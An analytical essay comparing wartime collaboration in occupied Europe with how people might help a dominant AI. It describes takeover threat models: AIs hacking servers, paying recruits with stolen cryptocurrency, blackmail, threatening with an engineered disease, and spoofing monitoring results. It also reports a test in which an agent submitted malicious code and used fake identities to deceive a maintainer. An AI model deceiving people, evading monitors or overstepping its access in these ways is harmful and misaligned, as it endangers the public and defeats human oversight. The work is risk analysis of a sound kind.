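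The Germans gave General Andrei Vlasov an army only in the last months of the war. He had helped to defend Moscow in 1941, and after they captured him in July 1942 he offered to lead Russians against Stalin. German officers used his name on leaflets urging Soviet soldiers to desert. In June 1943 Hitler ruled out a real Russian army, saying in effect that Vlasov was useful only as propaganda. In September 1944 Himmler met him and agreed to let him form divisions under his own command. Vlasov announced a committee for the liberation of the peoples of Russia in Prague that November, when the Red Army was already in East Prussia.

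One of Vlasov's divisions fought briefly on the Oder in April 1945. In early May it turned on the Germans and helped the Czech uprising in Prague, but this did not save its men. The Soviets captured Vlasov and hanged him in 1946. His army had almost no value by the time he got it, though in 1942 it might have been a serious political threat to Stalin.

### The commitment problem

Political scientists call this difficulty a *commitment problem*. One side asks for help now and promises something in return later, but by then it will be strong enough to break the promise, and nobody will be able to enforce it. The other side should expect this and give less help, or insist on receiving its share first. Quisling could supply volunteers in 1941, but a Germany that had beaten the Soviet Union would not have needed them, and he could not have forced Hitler to keep a promise.

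Collaborators had little bargaining power. Before he collaborated, a politician could still seek support from other voters or from the British. Afterwards his compatriots hated him, and he depended on the occupier for his office and often for his safety. Henningsen writes that Quisling's power rested on German backing and on fear. The Germans therefore did not have to compete with anyone for his services. His unpopularity also made him less useful to them, because they mainly wanted a local leader whom people would obey.

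While Germany was winning, it had no reason to keep a promise of independence, so such a promise was worth little. By 1944 it needed more help and had more reason to be generous, but it would soon be unable to give anything.

Some of the evidence fits a simpler explanation, that Hitler never meant to share power with anyone. He needed men far more in 1944 than in 1940, yet he still offered the Poles almost nothing, even though Frank had asked for milder treatment of them in 1943. Need alone did little to change Hitler's policy where he wanted the land. Racial doctrine does not fully explain this either, since he gave states to the Slovaks and the Croats, who were also Slavs.

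### Denmark, Slovakia and Croatia

Germany kept some of its bargains for years. On the day it invaded Denmark, it promised to respect the country's independence and territory. It interfered more and more, taking Danish torpedo boats in 1941 and forcing a change of prime minister in November 1942, but it left Danish institutions in place until August 1943.

The Danish bargain avoided much of the commitment problem. The Danes already controlled their institutions, so they did not have to wait for Germany to hand anything over. They also supplied food continually, which Germany would have put at risk by breaking the arrangement. By contrast, Vichy had offered bases and Quisling had offered volunteers in the hope of a later settlement. The Danish cabinet also still had the support of most voters, so it was able to stop cooperating, and it did so when the Germans demanded too much.

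The people in Denmark who most wanted a German victory got much less. Frits Clausen, the leader of the Danish Nazis, hoped the Germans would put him in office, but they kept working with the elected politicians.

Slovakia had less choice. In March 1939 Hitler told the Slovak politician Jozef Tiso that unless the Slovaks declared independence from Czechoslovakia, he would leave them to their fate, which meant a Hungarian takeover. They declared independence, and Tiso got a country with its own government and army. On 23 March Germany signed a treaty to protect Slovakia. Hungary attacked the same day, and Germany let Hungary keep a strip of eastern Slovakia.

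Tiso's government kept real powers until 1944 and used some of them to persecute Jews. In 1942 it agreed to pay Germany 500 Reichsmarks for each Jew deported, and in return Germany promised that the deportees would never come back. The government deported about 58,000 people, and Germany murdered nearly all of them. In August 1944, when part of the Slovak army rose against Tiso and his German allies, German troops occupied the country.

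When the Germans invaded Yugoslavia in April 1941, they first asked Vladko Maček, the leader of the largest Croatian party, to head a Croatian government under them. He refused, and they then accepted Ante Pavelić, whose fascist movement, the Ustaša, had only a few thousand members. Pavelić received a state that included all of Bosnia. A month later he had to sign over much of the Dalmatian coast to Italy, which had sheltered him in exile, and German and Italian troops stayed in the country.

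Croatian and Slovak nationalists could still find a state under German supervision worth having. It also let them attack people they already hated, and Croatia's Ustaša murdered more than 300,000 Serbs, Jews and Roma. Germany was willing to grant these states because it wanted to break up Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia, had no plans to settle either territory with Germans on a large scale, and was short of troops to govern Croatia directly. Both states disappeared when Germany was defeated in 1945.

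### Carrying on after the promises failed

Some people stopped collaborating when they saw what Germany was offering. Most of the Lithuanian ministers refused to stay on as advisers to the Germans in August 1941, and many of Bandera's followers went underground and eventually fought the Germans. They had other ways to pursue independence, which Mussert did not. According to Streven, he protested each German demand but accepted them all to keep what influence he had. His SS-minded rivals in the party would gladly have replaced him, and he could tell himself that this would be worse for the country.

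The threshold model used earlier for expectations of victory can show how much a broken promise should matter. Let *q* be the chance that the occupier, if it wins, actually pays the reward *R*. With *S* as the punishment for having helped the loser and *C* as the cost of refusing, helping is the better choice when:

*p* > (*S* − *C*) / (*qR* + *S*)

If *S* = 6 and *C* = 2, a clerk who expects a small reward of 2 and trusts the occupier completely has a threshold of 4/8, or 0.5. If he thinks the promise is worthless, his threshold rises to 4/6, or about 0.67. A party leader who hopes to govern his country might value the reward at 10. His threshold starts at 4/16, or 0.25, and also rises to about 0.67 once he stops believing the promise. Broken promises should therefore have put off ambitious leaders much more than ordinary clerks.

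Quisling and Mussert carried on anyway. Fear of punishment at home may have kept them going, as it may have for the Milice men of 1944. Both leaders also believed in much of what Germany was doing. Quisling seems to have kept thinking that Hitler would give something in return if Norway gave more. After the talks of 1942 failed, he tried to win back favour by finding more volunteers for the front.

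Vichy's leaders still had their National Revolution to carry out at home. The Lithuanians who volunteered in 1944 had given up on German promises of independence. They expected the Red Army to return and wanted weapons before it did, and Germany could supply those weapons at once.

When Quisling last saw Hitler, in January 1945, he asked for more self-government and an end to German interference, and Hitler refused again. In May, after Hitler's death, Quisling proposed to share power with the government returning from London. He surrendered to the Norwegian police on 9 May and, according to Henningsen, had not expected them to lock him up.

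## Which motives would carry over to a dominant AI

People collaborated with the German occupation for many reasons, but each reason depended on certain conditions. The wish to be on the winning side could lead Norwegians to collaborate only once Germany seemed to be winning, and Dutch clerks could follow orders only because their offices stayed open. An AI seeking human help would have to create similar conditions or find them already in place.

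### The arguments that people would help

Holden Karnofsky thinks AIs could recruit people through deception, threats and sincere promises. He writes on Cold Takes that helpers could also benefit immediately, because AIs could give them valuable inventions or instructions for making a lot of money. He suggests that AIs could threaten key people, such as political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs.

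Karnofsky's argument does not require many helpers. In one version, people have deliberately limited human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computers. A single AI then breaks into some servers, makes a few copies of itself and recruits a few people, who rent more computers for it. To outsiders, the group might look like a small trading firm. The AI could still find enough help if almost everyone it approached refused, whereas Germany needed tens of thousands of local officials and would have struggled if most had refused.

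Carl Shulman is more concerned with states. He told Patel that if the United States and its allies led in AI, the countries behind them might give a lot for the newest systems. An AI that had escaped its developers could offer that technology to a country such as North Korea, Russia or China in return for workers and sites for robots and server farms that the AI would control. The government could check some of the benefits immediately, so it would not have to rely entirely on promises. It would also know that if it refused, the leading powers would pull further ahead or another country might take the deal. All the lagging countries might be safer if none of them accepted, but none would want to be the only one that refused.

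Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. He hoped even China or Russia would not be. He found it easier to imagine an AI posing as a criminal gang that needed a server farm. Shulman replied that the AI could make many arguments, including that AIs had never elected the officials who governed them, that it had nothing against humanity, and that treating its helpers well would take few of its resources. It could also threaten the country or its leader, whom it might have learned a great deal about by hacking.

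Shulman's reply is hard to test because he assumes an AI that negotiates better than any human politician. Patel is probably right that few governments would knowingly make such a bargain while they still felt safe. When Darlan bargained with Germany in 1941, France had already lost the war. An undefeated government could more easily refuse. It might also misunderstand the deal, since officials who believed they could switch the AI off at any time would think they were buying a product.

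Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, ask why people whom AI threatens might fail to unite against it. Their model has two opposing human movements. One wants to limit AI to uses that help people rather than replace them, and the other wants no such limits. Each member of the first movement must decide whether to pay a cost *c* so that the movement can unite, which would raise its chance of winning from *q*₀ to *q*₁. Victory would bring the member a benefit *b* in every later period. If the member discounts the future at a rate *r*, these benefits are worth *B* = *b*/(*e*ʳ − 1) today. The member refuses to pay when:

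(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *B* < *c*

Suppose *B* is 100 and *c* is 5. If unity raises the chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent, it is worth 10 to the member, which is more than *c*, so the member supports it. A *defeatist* thinks the other side is so strong that unity would raise the chance only from 1 to 2 percent. That is worth 1, which is less than *c*, so the defeatist does not support it. A *collaborationist* expects to be better off if the other side wins, so *B* is negative, and would oppose unity even if *c* were zero. Hoffmann used "collaborationist" for people who shared the occupier's ideology, but in this model it covers anyone who expects to gain from the other side's victory.

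In Park and Tegmark's model, people choose only whether to support unity, so the defeatist and the collaborationist do the same thing. In occupied Europe they usually behaved differently. Many people who thought Germany had won just waited, while convinced supporters joined parties or the SS. The model therefore does more to explain why an AI might meet little resistance than why anyone would actively help it.

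### Conviction

Most Europeans who collaborated from conviction already had a cause, such as Flemish independence or the defeat of the French left, and saw Germany as a way to advance it.

A few prominent people have said they would welcome, or at least not mind, AI replacing humanity. Park and Tegmark quote the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who said people should embrace and prepare for "succession" to AI rather than resist it. They also cite a report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, asked Elon Musk why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence. They list both as examples of collaborationism, but the comparison is loose, because a person can hope that AI will one day succeed humanity and still refuse to help a particular AI that lies to its developers.

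An AI might more easily recruit people who have no views on AI but hate their own government. It could offer them help against that government, much as the German invasion gave Pétain's supporters a chance to act against the republic. It could also tell each person something different, whereas a party leader like Doriot had to give one speech to a whole hall. Its followers might compare what it had told them, though, and people who want incompatible things do not easily form a movement. It seems very likely that an AI could find a few convinced helpers, but much less likely that it could build a party the size of Mussert's from conviction alone.

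### Expected victory

In the summer of 1940, German soldiers in the streets of Paris made it look obvious which side was winning. An AI's rise might be much less visible. In the scenario that worries Shulman most, AIs gain control of the computers that people use to monitor them. The monitoring results stay good while people build more factories and robots, and the takeover becomes obvious only when the machines stop obeying. In the threshold model, people's estimate of the AI's chances would then jump from very low to very high, leaving almost no time to pick a side while their help could still affect the result.

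A long, open struggle would be more like the occupation. Karnofsky imagines AIs holding a base that governments hesitate to attack, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. People living nearby could watch the base grow and adjust their behaviour. Even then, people who expected AI to overtake humans could not infer from that which AI would win, and backing the wrong one could turn out as badly for them as backing Germany did for collaborators.

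The belief that AI will win is already easy to find. Sutton also called the succession to AI inevitable, and Park and Tegmark cite another example of defeatism, a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI will probably lead to the end of the world but that there will be great companies in the meantime. This attitude seems more likely to make people passive than helpful to AI. Defeatists overestimate AI, but underestimating it can also keep people from doing much to stop it. Many digital artists waited in 2022 because they thought people were exaggerating the threat from AI art, and within a year it was taking their work.

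### Careers and profit

Ambitious people could gain from the occupation because the Germans controlled appointments to existing offices. They could, for example, make an NSB member mayor of Vlaardingen. An AI would have no such posts to offer until it controlled a company or a government, or reached an agreement with people who did. Ambition therefore seems a weak reason to help an AI early on. It would become much stronger if the AI were already working through a human government, because supporting the AI might then look like joining the faction that handed out the jobs.

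Money would be much easier to offer. German contracts attracted businessmen who had no interest in Nazism, partly because they could treat the work as ordinary trade and were paid in their own currency. Shulman thinks an AI could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, and use it to hire people over the internet, including criminals. Patel objected that the financial system is slow and that somebody has to open a bank account in person. Shulman answered that he had in mind small, secret jobs, not an army, which even tens of billions of dollars would not pay for.

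AI agents have already hired people for errands through the website RentAHuman, though the market seemed small. These workers knew they were working for software but had no reason to think they were helping it against anyone. An AI that hid its purpose could probably recruit many people this way.

Profit seems the wartime motive most likely to carry over at an early stage, because the AI would need only money and a way to send it. People who knew what they were helping with would presumably want more money than people who didn't, since they could go to prison. Some would still do it, just as Henneicke's men hunted Jews for bounties.

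### Fear

Fear was most effective in occupied Europe when people could see the danger for themselves, had no other way out and believed that the Germans would spare those who served. Shulman describes a case that would meet all three conditions. An AI releases a deadly disease and gives the remedy only to people or states that surrender. Everyone can see people dying without it. Those who surrender benefit immediately, as Soviet prisoners did when they enlisted and received food, so they don't have to trust a promise about life after the war.

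Patel suggested that governments would rather lose most of their population than lose all power to an AI. Shulman thought this was less clear for someone who had to choose between certain death and a promise that might be true. What happened in the German prison camps in 1941 supports Shulman, at least for individuals. If an AI could carry out such a threat, many people would probably give in. But the scenario assumes that the AI already has a weapon that could kill most of humanity, and that assumption is far more doubtful than the prediction that people would give in.

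Blackmail would require much less. An AI that had read a manager's private messages could threaten to publish them. But unlike a starving prisoner, the manager could go to the police, and each new threat would make the AI more likely to be exposed. Blackmail might work on only a few people, but one of them could be the person who decides whether to shut down a data centre.

### Routine orders

Many officials helped Germany because the orders came from their own ministry in the usual form. An AI that controlled the systems an organisation uses to send instructions could exploit the same habit of obeying routine orders. In another of Karnofsky's scenarios, AIs on a company's servers appear to be earning money for the company while they use its machines for their own purposes. The technicians would keep the machines running because that is their job.

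People might well help an AI out of routine more than from any other motive, but most would do so unknowingly. Unlike the Dutch clerks, who knew that Germany had occupied their country, these technicians might not know there was anything to refuse. If they found out, some would stop at once. Others might wait for instructions from above, as the French police did, and if the AI still controlled the channel for those instructions, it might tell them to carry on.

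In July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could solve a cybersecurity challenge, an AI agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. This was the most serious case in the tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

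SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned the maintainer about the code. The agent, which was running Anthropic's Mythos 5, argued with Demir in public through one account and supported itself through another. Demir began to doubt his judgement, but then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was malicious. He told Reuters he hadn't realised he was arguing with AI agents.

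The agent was deceiving both men, so the maintainer would not have been a knowing ally even if he had accepted the code. The agent was trying to complete its test and mistakenly thought that infecting the project would get it into the target system, so the episode does not show an AI seeking power. AISI had deliberately given it internet access and switched off some safeguards, and cannot be certain when it understood that its actions affected the real world. Still, the test is evidence that an AI can try to enlist people through deception without being told to. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. An AI may sometimes get help more easily from other AIs than from people.

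### Shielding others

Denmark's government could protect people for a time because Germany wanted Danish food and wanted the country to stay quiet. A government with power stations or land for data centres might have similar leverage if an AI still depended on them. Its ministers might believe that a deal would save lives, especially if countries that had refused one were already suffering. An engineer could face a smaller version of this choice if hospitals relied on a system that had become dangerous, since switching it off might kill patients.

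The wish to protect one's population would probably appear wherever an AI could make a believable threat, and people who would never help the AI for money might help it for this reason. Protection would also be a convenient excuse, as it was for Vichy's leaders. A government that only wanted the AI's technology could claim to be protecting its population.

### Attachment to the AI

People can also become attached to an AI itself, a motive with no close counterpart in the war. Veterans of Verdun stayed loyal to Pétain, but he did not talk regularly with each of them about their troubles, as a chatbot can with millions of people at once.

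The best evidence concerns GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI launched in May 2024 and used as the default in ChatGPT for more than a year. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested online under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days that month. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote of a companion called Rui that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Users who felt this way could not simply take their companion to another company, so they pressed OpenAI to bring the model back, which it did within days.

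OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and found that posting peaked around the retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust or a relationship with it, more than any other reason, while 29 percent mentioned users' rights and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement. These percentages are rough because another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts.

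Much of this was an ordinary consumer protest. Lai found demands about rights in 52 percent of posts that used strong words such as "forced" and in about 15 percent of the rest, though only 31 posts used such words. The people posting were a small and unusually committed group. They wanted a company to keep offering a product, which is lawful and very different from helping an AI escape human control.

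But users could keep a dangerous model running without meaning any harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to oppose its retirement. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because its answers had become too flattering, and Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model". If a model had a serious hidden fault, its users might campaign just as hard for it, and the company might give in because they were paying customers. Attachment seems very likely to make some people oppose a shutdown, but it is much less clear how many would break the law for an AI.

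### A man who tried to free a chatbot

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, may have been willing to go that far. His father sued Google in March 2026 over his death, alleging that Gavalas treated Google's chatbot Gemini as his wife and came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami airport (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*). Fortune (2026) reports that he also believed it was a superintelligence and that his task was to free it from "digital captivity".

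In late September 2025, Gavalas went to the area with knives to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* says he was allegedly acting on the chatbot's instructions, which included leaving no witnesses. No truck came, and he killed himself a few days later. Google said Gemini is designed not to encourage violence, and that the chatbot had told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline.

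If the lawsuit is accurate, Gavalas thought he was helping an AI against the people who held it captive, much as a knowing ally would. But he was deluded about the captivity, and the allegations do not establish that Gemini was pursuing any goal of its own against human control. He therefore differs from a collaborator like Quisling, who understood whom he was serving. He was going through a divorce and, according to the family's lawyer, had first turned to the chatbot for comfort and to talk about video games. His case still suggests that an AI without any real power might get someone to take extreme risks without paying or threatening them.

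Neither the GPT-4o campaign nor the Gavalas lawsuit provides clear evidence of anyone knowingly allying with an AI. Such people may still have existed, since anyone who deliberately helped an AI get around its developers would have good reason to keep quiet. If they did it by renting a server in their own name, they would look like any other customer.

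## Where the comparison with occupation breaks down

Without a clear case of a knowing ally to study, anyone who expects such people to appear has to rely on how much a dominant AI would resemble an occupying power. The comparison assumes four things about the situation in which people would choose:

1. The AI has already won, or seems about to.
2. It needs people's work and cooperation for as long as it rules.
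3. It could still lose, because someone outside its control might defeat it.
4. People know that they are dealing with a hostile power and can decide whether to serve it.

All four were broadly true of western Europe in the autumn of 1940, but any of them could be false of an AI. If any were, wartime behaviour would be a poorer guide to what people would do, though they would not always be less likely to help the AI.

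### Helping before the AI has won

The German army conquered Norway, the Netherlands and France with hardly any help from their inhabitants. Nearly all collaboration came afterwards, when Germany needed people to run the occupied countries. An AI, by contrast, might need human help most while it was still weak. Shulman told Patel that an AI would be most vulnerable early on, because the large data centres it ran on would be easy to find, so he tends to expect a takeover to begin in secret, if secrecy is possible.

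An AI that stayed hidden until people had built its robots and factories would hardly need human allies by the time it showed itself. But Shulman thinks it might act earlier, perhaps to avoid being discovered or replaced by newer AIs. It would then need help, but few people would have reason to think it was winning. The wish to join the winning side would therefore become strong only once the AI had little use for helpers.

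Among wartime collaborators, those who worked for Germany before its army arrived are the closest parallel to people who help an AI before it becomes dominant. Quisling went to Berlin in December 1939, and German military intelligence trained some of Bandera's followers before the attack on the Soviet Union. Such people were rare, and most already had a political cause.

Someone who helped an AI early would also have to worry about the police. A Norwegian who joined the party in 1940 risked punishment only if the exiled government came back, but the police could arrest someone within days for hiding an AI's servers. Refusing to help would often carry no penalty, which reduces *C*, the cost of refusing, to 0 in the threshold model. With a reward *R* of 2 and a punishment *S* of 6, a person then helps only if they think the AI's chance of winning is above 6/8, or 0.75, compared with 0.5 when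 *C* was 2. Few people would put an AI's chances that high so early.

Money paid in advance could make up for this. If the helper receives *A* at the start and keeps it whoever wins, the threshold becomes (*S* − *C* − *A*) / (*R* + *S*). A payment of 5 would lower it from 0.75 to 0.125. An AI with stolen money might therefore find helpers long before anyone expected it to win, but it would probably have to keep paying them.

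There may also be a stage in between, when an AI has not taken over anything but can already deter governments from destroying its servers. Shulman thinks an AI could do this if it were able to kill most people with an engineered disease, much as a nuclear power can deter an attack. It could then strengthen the countries that sided with it. He says American forces inflicted about a hundred times the losses they suffered in the initial invasions of Iraq, largely because their weapons were better aimed, and he expects AI to improve aiming much further. This stage would resemble occupied Europe most closely, since everyone could see the AI's power and it would still want allies, though it would need fewer of them if they were stronger.

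### Whether the AI would go on needing people

Germany needed local workers and officials throughout the war. Patel suggested that conquerors usually spare a population because much of a territory's value lies in the people who live there. An AI might want land, energy and machines without wanting the people.

Shulman thought that whether an AI needed the human economy would depend on its technology. An AI might not care whether most copies of it survived a war, as long as a few remained with enough equipment to rebuild industry. He called this equipment a seed, a set of machines that can make more machines and eventually everything else. An AI with a seed could destroy the human economy and start again. But building one would be extremely difficult, because making computer chips alone takes enormous supply chains today. Until it had a seed, an AI that killed or drove away the workforce would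 be harming itself.

A helper's bargaining position would therefore get worse over time. Germany made its most generous offers when it was losing and short of men. An AI that was gaining strength and building robots would have less reason to offer people anything, just as more of them became willing to serve. Some might offer to help only after the AI had stopped needing them. The Jewish workers at Trawniki had relied on being useful to the Germans and were killed anyway.

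People would also lose the power to refuse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces, and that these people can disobey orders or let the government fall. In October 1942 the Germans could not fill their trains from France, because Vichy had suspended large-scale arrests. If machines had made the arrests, the Germans would not have needed Vichy. Germany depended heavily on ordinary officials to comply, but an AI that had automated their work would not need their compliance.

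### No army from outside

Many people in occupied Europe waited to see who would win, which made sense because Allied armies might come. If an AI had defeated or taken over every state, there would be no outside army to wait for.

People might still resist from within. Patel pointed out that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten American forces that had far better weapons. Shulman answered that the Americans could destroy any fixed position in those wars, but legal and moral limits kept them from suppressing violence between individuals. He thinks an AI would be especially good at suppressing it, because it could watch and listen through billions of smartphones and would have enough computing power to follow what each person was doing. Fighters who threw away their phones would still have to hide from satellites and other sensors. Shulman concludes that people would have to stop a takeover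 much earlier, because an uprising afterwards would fail.

He assumes that the AI has already forced governments to surrender and can act on whatever it sees. If so, surveillance would change collaboration as well as resistance. The German police paid Dutchmen to find Jews in hiding because the police could not find enough on their own, but an AI that could see everyone would have little need for informers.

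In the threshold model, a permanent victory means that *p*, the chance of the AI winning, is close to 1. The punishment for having helped the loser then hardly matters, so the model predicts that almost everyone offered a reward or threatened with a loss will give in. But human help would matter least at that stage. Earlier, outside powers, including governments with AIs of their own, would still exist and might punish helpers severely. The lack of a liberator would therefore better explain why people submitted to an AI that had already won than why they had helped it win.

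### Losing control without choosing a side

Kulveit and colleagues raise a more basic objection to comparing AI with an occupier. They describe how people could lose control of the economy, culture and government without any coordinated attempt by AI to seize power.

Institutions serve people partly because people can vote, strike and take their business elsewhere. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a more important reason may be that institutions cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and about 60 percent of output pays for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work.

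If AI could do that work better and more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose business to those that did not. Wages would shrink, and people would lose influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, much like a state funded by oil. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the process harder to stop. People might grow richer for a time while losing influence. In the worst case, AI systems would outbid them for land and energy until many could not afford to live.

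A gradual loss of control to AI involves no occupying power, so a manager who replaces her accounts department with AI to keep her company in business is not collaborating by Lemmes's definition. Dutch officials became involved in deportation by small steps, which is a partial parallel, but they knew that Germany had invaded and could at least ask which German demand went too far. Norway's Supreme Court resigned after Terboven told it that it could not review his decrees. A gradual loss of control might have no equivalent moment.

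People might notice what was happening, though, and switch to AI systems that served them better. Governments would also have strong reasons not to hand power to machines they could not control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would wear down anyone who tried to hold back, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. They also think that making each AI do what its designers intended would not be enough. That is plausible, since an obedient AI could still work for a company that no longer needed people. But their argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly every kind of work, and on governments failing to respond over what could be many years.

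The choice might stay unclear even if an AI were hostile. It could remain useful to many people while it gained power, and each suspicious act might have an innocent explanation. Some people would want to shut it down, and others would consider that an extreme response to a fault in a good product. People in Oslo in 1940 disagreed about how to treat the Germans, but they all knew that the Germans had invaded. If people could not agree that an AI was an enemy, many might help it, with very few of them knowing that it was hostile.

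### Whether helpers could trust an AI

People who knowingly helped an AI in return for a later reward would have the same problem as Quisling, who had no way to make Hitler keep a promise. In the threshold model, *q* is the chance that the winner delivers the reward, so a doubtful promise reduces the reward's expected value from *R* to *qR*. With *R* = 2, *S* = 6 and *C* = 2, someone who thinks there is only a one in four chance that the AI will deliver has a threshold of 4/6.5, or about 0.62, instead of 0.5. If refusing carries no penalty (*C* = 0), the same doubt raises the threshold from 0.75 to 6/6.5, or about 0.92.

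The best reason to think *q* might be high is Shulman's point that an AI would have to give up little to treat its helpers well. An AI that controlled most of the world's industry could keep a few thousand helpers in comfort with a tiny fraction of its output. Hitler, by contrast, could not have given Ukrainians an independent state and also settled their land with Germans.

But if nobody can enforce a promise, the AI could easily break it, even if keeping it would take little effort. The AI would need some reason to keep it. It might value honesty, perhaps because of how its developers had trained it, although an AI that had deceived its developers would give people little reason to expect that. If several AIs shared power, one might keep its promises to people so that the others would trust it. An AI with no rivals and no further need of people would not have that reason.

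Helpers would also find it hard to estimate *q*. Shulman hopes that researchers can learn to detect lies from an AI's internal workings, but those tools would run on computers that the AI might already control. Knowing the AI for a long time might not help much either. Patel gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades convincing Southern segregationists that he was their ally. They helped him rise, and as president he pushed through the civil rights laws they opposed.

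The model so far assumes that one person's help makes no difference to who wins, which was reasonable for a clerk in occupied Amsterdam. It might be wrong for someone who runs a data centre. Suppose an AI's victory would cost this person *L*, along with everyone else, and that their help would raise its chance of winning by *d*. The threshold, now for the AI's chance of winning with their help, becomes:

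(*S* − *C* + *dL*) / (*qR* + *S*)

Let *L* = 100, with *R* = 2, *S* = 6, *C* = 2 and *q* = 0.25 as before. If the person's help raises the AI's chances by one percentage point, the threshold is 5/6.5, or about 0.77. If it raises them by five points, the threshold is 9/6.5, which is more than 1, so the person should refuse however likely the AI is to win. It would therefore be easier for an AI to recruit many people for small jobs than one person for a decisive job, provided that person understood the stakes.

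A threat of death could reverse this. If the AI promises to spare the data centre manager when it kills everyone else, *R* is also 100 and the threshold falls to 9/31, or about 0.29, although the manager still thinks the promise is probably false. People who expected to die otherwise could side with the AI without trusting it very much.

### Recruiting millions at once

Recruiting depends only on what people believe *q* to be, and an AI might be good at persuading them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI with that of skilled humans. In most of their experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

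Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. Elite debaters, who had prepared and could win cash prizes, moved it by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. In a separate test, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI increased it by 21 pence.

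The advantage seems to have come from how much the AI wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and whether the claims were true made little difference.

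Tailoring arguments to each person, the danger many people expect from AI, has added little persuasive power in some experiments. In an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that giving the AI information about the person added only 0.43 points on average. Other results are more mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies in which tailored messages did better than generic ones, as well as large studies that found little benefit. It also describes experiments in which an AI's emotional style changed how much people trusted it but did not consistently change what they gave to charity. An AI that had read years of someone's private messages might still have stronger effects, because the 2025 experiments used only a person's stated views and basic facts such as age and party.

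The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the most they could lose was £1. Persuading them is very different from persuading someone to risk prison. But in most cases they had only one conversation with a persuader on an issue, whereas an AI could talk to someone every day. Shulman does not regard propaganda as decisive, because people resist persuasion, but he thinks it could make the difference when combined with threats and bribes.

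An AI could also approach far more people than a German recruiter could. If it made an offer to ten million people and one in 10,000 accepted, it would have 1,000 helpers. But if one in 100 reported the offer, the authorities would receive 100,000 reports. Openly recruiting millions would therefore suit an AI that no longer needed to hide. An AI in hiding could use private data to pick out the people most likely to agree. The SS did something similar in Denmark in 1940, when it recruited secretly through the Danish Nazi party, but it could reach only people the party already knew.

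### The allies of Cortés

Shulman prefers a different precedent, which he takes from an OpenAI employee's analysis. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. His men had better weapons and could win local battles, but the Aztecs and their subjects vastly outnumbered them. Cortés won because peoples who resented Aztec power joined him, and most of the army that took the Aztec capital in 1521 was local. Shulman calls the Spaniards a Schelling point, an obvious choice that people can converge on without first agreeing to. The Aztecs' enemies had not managed to unite until the Spaniards gave them someone to gather around. After the conquest, the Spanish gradually subjugated these allies too. Patel adds that the British East India Company expanded in India by allying with one kingdom against another.

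The conquest of Mexico is a better comparison for an early-stage AI than occupied Europe is. Cortés needed allies before he had won, and he would probably have died without them. His allies could judge his weapons from seeing them in battle, but knew almost nothing about Spain or what it would do with their country. No outside power came to free them afterwards. They also had an enemy of their own, so they could think of themselves as using the Spaniards. A government that accepted an AI's help against a stronger rival might reason the same way.

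The conquest of Mexico is a worse guide in other respects. The Spanish wanted local people to work for them and pay tribute, so they still needed the population long after they had won, whereas an AI with robots might not. Smallpox killed a large part of the population during the war, and historians disagree about how much disease contributed to the victory. Spain's local allies were mostly whole communities following their rulers, so they are a better comparison for governments than for an engineer deciding whether to take a bribe.

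There is also far less evidence about motives than for the 1940s. There are no party cards or police interrogations, and much of the story comes from the conquerors. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that Spanish accounts presented the conquest as a just war and treated the local people as exotic and childlike. Cortés also had an interest in describing his allies as grateful for his help.

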